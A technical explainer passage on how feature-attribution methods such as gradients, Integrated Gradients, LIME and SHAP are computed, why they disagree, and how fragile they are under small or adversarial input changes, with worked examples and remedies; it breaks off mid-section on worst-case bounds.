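# The fragility of feature-attribution explanations and their limits for non-expert users

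## What feature attributions are and how they are computed

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input to a machine-learning model, meant to measure how much that input contributed to one prediction. The inputs, or features, may be the pixels of an X-ray, the words of a message, or the age and income on a loan application. With most methods, a positive number means that the feature raised the prediction and a negative number means that it lowered it; a few methods give only the size of the effect. For images, software usually displays the numbers as a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map.

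Feature attributions are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure computes them after the model is trained. This procedure is needed for models too large to read, such as neural networks and collections of hundreds of decision trees, but not for a short scoring formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from interpretability and causal effect, which people often confuse with it. Interpretability, as the paper uses the term, is a property of the model, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. A causal effect is what would happen if someone intervened to change a feature. An attribution measures a causal effect only under assumptions about how the data arose. Studies rarely state these assumptions, and they hold even less often.

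### Who uses them, and for what

Financial firms rely heavily on attributions. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey answered by 118 firms, found that 81% of those already using AI had some explainability method in place. The most popular methods were feature importance (72%), which ranks a model's features overall, and SHAP (64%), which scores the features of individual predictions. These figures are two years old, and firms had until 31 July 2026 to answer the next round (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*).

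Medical studies often use the same few methods. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review of 36 studies, counted SHAP in about 21 of them, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, also from 2026, describes a rough split, with SHAP common for tables of patient data and Grad-CAM for medical images. Of the 15 language-processing experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight mentioned SHAP and seven LIME, for tasks such as detecting hate speech and matching résumés to vacancies. Practice varies more than these counts suggest. In the survey of researchers and practitioners in *Position* (2026), feature attribution was the most popular class of explanation, at 70.6%, but respondents named 16 different techniques within it.

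Feature attributions were originally used for debugging. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It got 94% of unseen messages right. An attribution for one message showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned an accident of the data set, which could not be seen from its accuracy score.

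In a study of how organisations used explanations, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) found that most deployments served the engineers who built the models, and few served the people whom the models affected. Other uses show attributions to people who are not engineers. For example, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suggest showing a doctor which part of a scan led to a recommendation, so that the doctor can learn the model's strengths and weaknesses and compensate for them.

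### Gradients

One small example will do for all the main methods. A lender scores applicants by the formula

score = 2 + 0.04 × age + 0.00002 × income.

An applicant aged 30 who earns 40,000 gets a score of 2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 4.0. Past applicants are 45 years old and earn 50,000 on average, so their average score is 2 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 4.8. Nobody would need a post-hoc explanation of a formula this simple, but it lets a reader check every attribution by hand.

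The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly and the others stay put:

$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the case and $\phi_i$ the attribution to feature $i$. The gradient of the lender's model is 0.04 per year of age and 0.00002 per unit of income for every applicant. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens et al., 2009) explained classifiers using the gradient of the probability that a case belongs to a class.

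Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image networks. Their argument starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. They differentiated the logit, the raw score for a class. (The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, so a class's probability can rise merely because the other logits fall.) They then took the gradient's absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest value across each pixel's colour channels. A single backward pass through the network yields the whole map. The bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. The map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, but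 not how the score came to be as high as it is.

Multiplying each gradient by the feature's own value gets closer to that:

$$\phi_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the lender's applicant 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 for age and 0.00002 × 40,000 = 0.8 for income. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret this product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero. For a linear formula, the estimate is exact. The two numbers add up to 2.0, the difference between the applicant's output of 4.0 and the 2.0 the formula would give if age and income were both zero. Multiplying by the input makes these zero values the standard of comparison, though nobody chose them.

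### Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures a function's slope at a single point, so it can miss a feature's effect on the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both gradient methods assign the feature an attribution of zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at $x=0$.

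Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs an explicit baseline $x'$, a single reference input such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, takes the gradient at every point along the way, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

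In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. On a real network, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

The gradient of the lender's model is the same everywhere, so averaging it has no effect and only the choice of baseline matters. With the average applicant as the baseline, age gets 0.04 × (30 − 45) = −0.6 and income gets 0.00002 × (40,000 − 50,000) = −0.2. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are again 1.2 for age and 0.8 for income.

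### LIME

LIME, the method that exposed the newsgroup classifier, needs neither gradients nor any access to the model's interior. It imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one case. The first step is to describe the case in terms that a person can follow, as a row of ones and zeros. For a text these record which words are present, and for an image which patches of similar pixels are. LIME then makes many altered copies by switching some of the ones to zero, in effect deleting words or greying out patches, and runs the model on every copy. Last, it fits a linear model $g$ to the answers, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. In symbols, it looks for the $g$ that minimises

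$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

where $z'$ is the row of ones and zeros for the copy $z$, $D$ measures how far the copy is from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The term $\Omega$ caps the number of features in the explanation, so that it stays short. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop in under three seconds, while a large image network took about ten minutes.

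With two features, the lender's applicant has only four versions. Suppose switching a feature off means replacing its value with the background average. The model then gives 4.0 with both features on, 4.2 with only age on, 4.6 with only income on, and 4.8 with neither. A linear model that starts at 4.8, subtracts 0.6 when age is on and subtracts 0.2 when income is on fits all four outputs exactly, however the versions are weighted. If the cap allowed only one feature, the explanation would list age and omit income.

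### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players, and the proceeds are the gap between this prediction and the average one. Start from the average prediction, when nothing about the case is known. Reveal the features one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change in the expected prediction at the moment of its arrival. The credit may depend on the order, so average over all possible orders. The formula for this is

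$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where $N$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S$ runs over the groups that might arrive before feature $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group does. The quantity $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) give an example in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* where the order in which features are considered matters. A model puts a patient's disease risk at 80 if the patient has both fever and cough, and at 0 otherwise. All four combinations are equally common, so the average risk is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, learning of the fever first raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and learning of the cough then raises it to 80. In the reverse order, the cough adds 20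 and the fever adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom 30 points. When the researchers asked 34 online participants to divide the 60-point increase between the symptoms, the most common answer was an even split.

The difficult part is $v(S)$, because a model cannot run with a feature missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average prediction over cases that share the known values:

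$$v(S)=E\bigl(f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr)$$

That is hard to estimate. A common shortcut keeps the known values and fills in the rest from background data, a sample of other cases, ignoring any correlation between the known features and the filled-in ones:

$$v(S)=E\bigl(f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr)$$

with $\bar S$ for the features that are absent. The two definitions agree if the features are independent of one another, and in general they do not agree otherwise.

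With the shortcut, revealing age first in the lender's case moves the score from 4.8 to 4.2, and revealing income then moves it to 4.0. Revealing income first moves the score from 4.8 to 4.6, and revealing age then moves it to 4.0. In both orders, age gets −0.6 and income gets −0.2. For any linear model, the shortcut makes each feature's attribution its coefficient times its distance from the background mean, $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-E(X_i))$. Under the first definition, the attributions would change if older applicants also tended to earn more, because learning an applicant's age would then change their expected income.

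Exact Shapley values need an answer for every possible group of features, and 20 features already form more than a million groups. There are two well-known ways around this. Kernel SHAP is LIME's regression with a particular set of weights. A copy with $|z'|$ of its $M$ features switched on gets the weight

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

and Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights and no penalty term, a regression over all the copies returns exactly the Shapley values. In practice the software uses a sample of copies and gets an approximation. Tree SHAP works only for models built from decision trees, where it exploits their branching structure to get exact values fast: 0.08 seconds for 1,000 trees over 100 features. Gradient boosting, which builds its models from trees, was the most common model type in the Bank of England's survey, with 32% of all uses.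 That probably has something to do with SHAP's standing among banks.

### Three methods for neural networks

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations*, distributes the output score backward through the network one layer at a time. If neuron $k$ has relevance $R_k$, each neuron $i$ that feeds into it receives $R_k\,a_iw_{ik}/\sum_h a_hw_{hk}$, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection. These shares add up to $R_k$, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

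*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on the actual input with its activity on a reference input and traces the difference in output back to the differences in the features. It chains together multipliers instead of gradients. Each multiplier is $m=C/\Delta x$, where $\Delta x$ is a neuron's difference from its reference activity and $C$ is the part of the output difference due to that difference. The features' contributions sum to the full difference in output.

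*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that uses the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer outputs a stack of small grids $A^k$, each showing where in the image some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes a weight $\alpha_k$ for each grid by averaging the gradient of the logit of the class being explained over that grid, then forms the heatmap $\max\bigl(0,\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\bigr)$. The heatmap is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper used, and shows only evidence for the class, since the formula sets negative values to zero.

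### Different questions, different numbers

The main methods give these results for the lender's applicant, with the average applicant as the point of comparison wherever the user can choose one.

| Method | What the numbers measure | Age | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Change in score per extra year or extra unit of income | 0.04 | 0.00002 | none (different units) |
| Gradient times input | Distance from an applicant with zero age and zero income | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
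| Integrated Gradients | Distance from the baseline applicant, along a straight line | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| LIME | Coefficients of a linear imitation near this applicant | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| SHAP | Distance from the average score, shared out over all orders | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Age counts in the applicant's favour by 1.2 on one row and against the applicant by 0.6 on another. Both numbers are correct, because the formula adds 1.2 points for being 30, which is 0.6 points less than it adds for being 45. A person who sees only one of the numbers may well get the opposite impression from a person who sees only the other.

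The last three rows agree because the model is linear. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, give a simple example in which it differs from a Shapley calculation. The model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight path from baseline to input. The first number is always the smaller along that path, so it gets all the credit. A Shapley calculation from the same baseline changes one number at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the second change is made, so each number gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

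### Three axioms

Researchers have no independent record of the correct attributions, so they often judge a method by axioms, which are general rules it should obey. Three axioms matter most here.

*Completeness* requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and its point of comparison:

$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

SHAP uses the average prediction in place of $f(x')$. In the lender example, the attributions of −0.6 and −0.2 add up to −0.8, which equals 4.0 − 4.8. In LRP, the attributions add up to the prediction itself.

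*Linearity* means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, $a f_1 + b f_2$, its attributions should be the same weighted sum of the attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$. Tree SHAP depends on this property to explain a model made of a thousand trees by explaining each tree separately and adding up the results.

*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they give equal outputs for every possible input, even if their internal structures differ. The reasoning is that credit for an output belongs to the inputs, regardless of how the network computes it.

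Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, linearity and implementation invariance. So do Shapley values computed from the model's outputs alone, as in Kernel SHAP, apart from sampling error. Plain gradients satisfy linearity and implementation invariance but fail completeness, and gradient times input also fails completeness when the model is nonlinear. LIME can also fail completeness, because its regression only approximates the model. LRP and DeepLIFT preserve the total score, but the way they pass scores from layer to layer breaks implementation invariance.

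Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of effects, only Shapley values satisfy completeness (which they call local accuracy) and two other conditions: an absent feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. The proof takes $v(S)$ as given, so it doesn't establish how absence should be defined. In the earlier example of the smaller of two numbers, two methods satisfy all three axioms above but disagree.

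### What trusting an explanation can mean

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Trusting an explanation is different from both, and can refer to at least three separate properties. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected definitions from the research literature and called these properties robustness, faithfulness and complexity.

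An explanation is stable, or robust, if it changes little when the input changes little. People tend to assume explanations are stable, so they apply the reasons given for one case to the next similar one. SHAP is stable on the lender's formula, where an otherwise identical applicant aged 31 gets −0.56 for age instead of −0.6.

Faithfulness means that the explanation captures how the model actually arrives at its output. Anyone can check this for the lender's model by comparing the explanation with the formula. A large network has no short formula, so people want an explanation of it but can't check that explanation the same way.

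The third property is complexity, which Subhash and colleagues define as the mental effort that an explanation demands. They note that formal measures of complexity are based on size, such as the number of features listed. Readers can still misread a short list, and only testing them can show whether they have understood it. For example, someone who sees "age: −0.6" may conclude that the lender marks people down for being old, when the formula favors older applicants and this applicant lost points for being younger than average.

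An explanation can have any of these properties without the others. A program that printed the same two numbers for every applicant would be stable and easy to read, but wrong about nearly all of them. A patient may learn nothing from a score for each of ten thousand pixels, even if the scores accurately describe the model.

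## Small changes to the input being explained

The lender's formula is linear, so a slightly different applicant gets slightly different attributions. Nonlinear models carry no such assurance, even very simple ones. Take a model that outputs the larger of two numbers, $f(x)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, and move its input from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01). The output rises from 1.00 to 1.01, a change most people would ignore. With a baseline of (0, 0) for the methods that need one, the attributions are:

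| Method | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.01) |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.50, 0.51) |

The gradient flips because only the larger number affects the output, and a different number is now the larger. Integrated Gradients also flips, because the straight line from (0, 0) to the first input stays where $x_1$ is larger, and the line to the second input stays where $x_2$ is larger. All the credit therefore goes to $x_1$ for the first input and to $x_2$ for the second. This flip is partly due to the choice of baseline. From a baseline of (0, 0.5), the attributions would only move from (0.02, 0.48) to (0, 0.51). Averaging along a path usually makes a jump smaller, but it can't guarantee that large jumps won't occur.

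The Shapley values barely change. At the first input, revealing $x_1$ raises the output by 1.00 if it is revealed first and by 0.01 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.505. The calculation uses only the model's outputs at four points, and none of those outputs changes by more than 0.02. The same reasoning applies to any continuous model with fixed background data, as long as the model isn't very steep. It fails for decision trees, whose output jumps at a split. A small change to the input can push one of SHAP's mixed inputs across a split without changing the actual prediction.

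Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* that LIME draws new random copies of the input on every run, so two explanations of the same input can have coefficients that differ in size or even in sign.

Many image networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. Sarpong and Commey note that the prediction of such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is piecewise constant. A small change to the input that crosses from one linear piece to the next hardly affects the prediction but changes the gradient abruptly.

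### Attacks on saliency maps

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, that a network called SqueezeNet classified correctly. For each one, they searched for a change to the pixels that would alter the saliency map as much as possible without altering the network's label. The network itself stayed fixed, unlike in studies of retraining. They limited how much any pixel could change, for example to 8 units on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. One version of the attack lowered the saliency scores of the highest-ranking pixels, another shifted the map's centre of mass, and a third moved the scores to a region the researchers chose. In one example, the network still classified a photograph as a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above the truck.

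The researchers compared maps from before and after each attack by rank correlation, which measures how similarly the maps rank the pixels, and by the overlap between their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. The attacks greatly reduced both measures for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack.

Random noise that raised or lowered every pixel by 8 units also reduced the average overlap to below 30% for all three methods. A viewer would probably notice less change than that figure suggests. According to the paper's appendix, the noise disturbed local patches but did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, and the movement of the centre of mass matched people's impression of change better than the other two measures did.

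Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. They picked a target map $h^t$, usually the explanation of some other image, and used gradient descent to find an altered image $x_{adv}$ that minimises

$$\|h(x_{adv})-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x_{adv})-g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target and the second keeps the output where it was. A photograph of a dog could thus receive the saliency map of a cat. Another image received a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

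They tested six methods on 100 images each: gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution. The classification never changed, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. The main tests used the VGG-16 network, and three other networks gave similar results.

These attacks need the network's internal gradients and up to a few thousand steps of optimisation, so they are weak evidence of how often a map goes wrong by accident. Vascotto and colleagues argue that tests of ordinary robustness should use altered inputs that resemble real data, because random changes often produce inputs unlike the model's training data.

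Both experiments and their networks are now old, but the problem persists. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured how far an attacker can turn the direction of a gradient map, on a scale from 0 (no change) to about 2 (complete reversal). An ordinary ResNet-50, a common image network, scored 0.61, a turn of about 35 degrees. A vision transformer, a more recent design, scored only 0.11. The scores varied widely, so neither number is a reliable guide to any single image.

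### Why so many pixels and so much curvature matter

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility by the number of inputs. For a small change $\delta$, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of the score's second derivatives. Consider a model that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a curve, $S=q(w^\top x)$. The relative change in each feature's gradient is

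$$\frac{w^\top\delta\;q''(w^\top x)}{q'(w^\top x)}$$

An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign makes $w^\top\delta$ equal to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal in size and their squares sum to one, this is $\epsilon\sqrt d$ for $d$ inputs. With 10,000 pixels, changing each one by an amount too small to see therefore has 100 times the effect it would have with a single pixel.

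This model is too simple to explain a scrambled map, though. The expression above is the same for every feature, so all the gradients grow or shrink together and keep their ranking. The direction that most changes the gradients is also the one that most changes the prediction. Deeper networks have neither limitation. On 1,000 small images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most changes the explanation was often nearly at right angles to the one that most changes the prediction, which is why an attack can alter the explanation with little effect on the prediction.

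Dombrowski and colleagues turned the role of curvature into a bound:

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two inputs for which the network gives the same output. All inputs with that output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. In the bound, $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, so only its direction matters, and that direction can turn only as fast as the surface bends.

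$\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value, and it measures the sharpest bend near $p$. On a circle of radius $r$, the curvature is $1/r$, and moving a distance $d$ around the circle turns the direction of travel by $d/r$ radians. The distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two inputs. This path can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two images that look alike may still be far apart along the surface.

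The second inequality concerns networks that use softplus, a smooth substitute for ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$$

The curve is nearly as sharp as ReLU when $\beta$ is large and more rounded when it is small. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem also assumes that the gradient does not vanish near $p$. With ReLU, the surface has corners where the curvature is unlimited, so the bound doesn't limit how much the gradient can change. The max function has a corner at (1, 1), beside the two inputs in the table. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a small value proves that the gradient is stable, but there may be no attack even when the value is large.

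### Paraphrased and repeated text

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so tests on language models swap synonyms, reorder passages or repeat them. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed SHAP scores for the words in film reviews that three small language models had classified as positive or negative. They then gave each word a 20% chance of being replaced with a synonym and computed the scores again. Their measure of consistency fell by roughly 9 to 14% for two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa. For BERT on one set of test sentences, it fell from 0.110 to 0.095.

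But the measure compares different sentences that share a label, not a sentence with its own paraphrase. The original sentences score 0.110, where 1 means identical, mostly because two positive reviews rarely get similar word scores, as expected. The fall after paraphrasing is evidence of some instability, but not a good estimate of how much any one explanation changes.

Similarity between text explanations is hard to measure, so some of their reported fragility is an artefact of the measures. If "film" replaces "movie" and keeps the same rank in the explanation, a simple count of shared words still falls. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) finds some of the usual similarity measures too sensitive for this reason, and proposes giving partial credit for synonyms. Its companion, *Quantifying True Robustness* (2025), adds that cutting an explanation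 down to its top few words often leaves words with no counterpart in the other explanation.

Repeating a fact in the input can change its attribution scores even when the model's answer and its dependence on the fact stay the same, and better measures won't remove this problem. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly whenever its prompt contains a certain fact, whether once or several times. If the prompt contains one copy, deleting it makes the answer wrong, so a score that measures the effect of deletion gives that copy full credit. If there are two copies, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both get zero. Shapley values give each of the two copies half the credit.

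*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observed this collapse in teams of language models working together on a task. The deletion scores fell to zero when every member had an identical clone.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) repeated, reworded and reordered parts of prompts, and counted only cases where the model's output stayed the same. The rank correlation between explanations was 0.81 for deletion scores and 0.68 for attention weights, which set how much each part of the text influences a language model's next step. The rankings therefore stayed mostly the same, and the bigger problem was how the methods divided credit among repeated parts. Deletion scores did this worse than attention weights in one test and much better in another. The tests had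 only 20 and 30 cases, so it's hard to say which result to believe.

Their own fix credits each passage with the information it adds to everything else in the prompt. If a passage appears twice, both copies in theory get zero, which they regard as correct because neither copy is necessary. An auditor who reads those zeros could easily conclude that the model ignored what the passage said.

### Is the method fragile, or the model?

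Ghorbani and colleagues cautioned against blaming the methods. A gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one input. An attack changes the input, and the new gradient correctly measures the sensitivity at the changed input. The researchers argued that any difference between the maps before and after the attack is "fundamentally due to the network itself being fragile". For example, with the max function at (1.00, 1.01), a slight increase in $x_1$ has no effect, so an attribution that still gave $x_1$ credit would misdescribe the slope.

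There is some evidence that models change internally more than their outputs suggest. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined not scores for words but language models' internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers try to interpret. Swapping one word for a synonym could reduce the overlap between the 20 most prominent features before and after the swap by 73% in the worst-affected layer. If the internals change that much, a changed attribution might be accurate. However, the tools that extract these features may themselves be unstable, so the result is not conclusive.

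Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tried to separate the two explanations with a new metric. They noticed that tests with random noise often measure the wrong thing. In one of their examples, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of 0.06 raised this to 85%. An explanation can hardly be at fault for changing when the model has changed its answer. They therefore count two inputs as similar only if they are close to each other and the model also gives the predicted class nearly the same logit. The metric is the average distance between the explanation of the original and the explanations of such similar inputs:

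$$\text{OSR}(x)=E\bigl[\|h(x)-h(\tilde x)\|_2\bigr],\qquad |F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\quad \|x-\tilde x\|_2\le\rho$$

where $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class $y$, and $\delta$ and $\rho$ set how far the logit and the input may move. To produce the similar inputs, they trained a separate image generator for every image, which took 46 seconds for a small picture and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

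If the new metric measures the explanation method separately from the model, it should rank methods in the same order on accurate and inaccurate models. Kiourti and colleagues trained one accurate and one inaccurate network on each of three image collections. On one collection, an older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the accurate network and fourth for the inaccurate network. The new metric ranked the methods in the same order for accurate and inaccurate networks.

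This is an improvement, but similar logits don't guarantee similar reasoning. The max function outputs 1.00 for both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), but its gradient flips between them. The new metric would penalize the gradient method for this even though both gradients are right. It would also give a perfect score to a program that returned the same map for every image.

The max example suggests that neither side is wholly right, because the flip arises from both a kink in the model and a method that looks only at the slope beside it. For the same function and the same two inputs, the gradients flip while the Shapley values move by at most 0.015. How much the flip matters depends on the use. An engineer who wants to know what a slight change would do at this exact input needs the gradient, including its jumps. Whether the model or the method is to blame, a doctor who sees one map and expects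 the same reasons to hold for the next, nearly identical scan will draw a wrong conclusion.

### Smoothing, and what it explains

The simplest remedy is to average maps over many copies of the input, each with random noise added, as SmoothGrad does. Dombrowski and colleagues instead replace the network's ReLU units with softplus units when computing the explanation, but keep the original network for predictions. They found that a softplus parameter $\beta$ of around 1 works well. Both techniques recovered much of the original map after an attack and were substantially harder to attack, even when the attacker knew about them. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while the softplus method needs one.

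The price is that the map now describes a different function. The average of the gradients over noisy copies is the gradient of the average output over those copies:

$$E\bigl[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\bigr]=\nabla E\bigl[f(x+\epsilon)\bigr]$$

So SmoothGrad explains a smoothed model, whose output is the original model's average output over many noisy copies of the input. In the max example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each number turns the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) into about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). These values describe the neighbourhood reasonably well, since either number may be the larger there, but they describe the original model poorly at (1.00, 0.99), where only the first number affects the output.

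The substitution is easier to see with softplus. If we write the max function with a ReLU and replace the ReLU with softplus, we get $\frac1\beta\log(e^{\beta x_1}+e^{\beta x_2})$. At $\beta=1$ the gradient is about (0.50, 0.50) at both inputs, which is stable for practical purposes, but the new function outputs 1.69 at the first input, where the real model outputs 1.00. At $\beta=100$ the output is much closer, at 1.003, but the gradient again changes from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.27, 0.73).

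A similar trade-off appears in real networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced units in a trained ResNet-50 with smooth ones. Its maps became almost impossible to manipulate, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, no better than chance. Using the smoothed network only to draw the maps would keep the original's accurate predictions, but the maps would then explain the inaccurate network instead of the one making the predictions. Kiourti and colleagues found a milder trade-off with SmoothGrad, which ranked second for robustness but last for fidelity. They measured fidelity by checking whether removing the high-scoring pixels lowered the output most.

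### Training a model whose explanations hold still

Another approach is to make the model itself less curved, so that its explanations don't need smoothing afterwards. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on a small set of photographs. Their results for the ResNet-50 follow. A lower sensitivity means that an attacker could change the map less.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Cost in training |
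|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 | Ordinary |
| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | Ordinary |
| Explicit penalty on input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | About 4 times slower |
| Training on attacked images | 78% | 0.21 | Extra passes at every step |
| Search for flat solutions | 79% | 0.30 | Extra passes at every step |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | Ordinary |

The last row is their own proposal, implicit curvature regularisation, which amounts to training with larger steps. Training adjusts a network's weights by repeatedly stepping downhill on its error. If the error curves with strength $\lambda$ in some direction, a step size $\eta$ larger than $2/\lambda$ overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than it started, so the weights can't settle there. Large steps therefore push training towards flatter regions. Gradients jump when curvature with respect to the inputs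 is high, and Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that lowering curvature with respect to the weights can lower this curvature too. The result depends on assumptions, including that training is close to finished and that signals in the network's layers meet a condition on how they change with the step size.

If the result holds up more widely, the method would be very useful, since accuracy rose as well. So far the evidence comes from fairly small image collections and networks trained from scratch. The method doesn't help a hospital or bank that buys a finished model. It also fails for explanations that use a transformer's attention weights. Softmax forces those weights to sum to one, and larger training steps tend to concentrate them on fewer parts of the image, which lets an attacker change them more. Replacing softmax helped, but the network could then no longer reuse the weights of existing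 models.

### Guarantees

None of these remedies promises that a particular explanation will hold. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, calculated how far an attribution $h$ could move under any change of length up to $\varepsilon$:

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2\le\xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon$$

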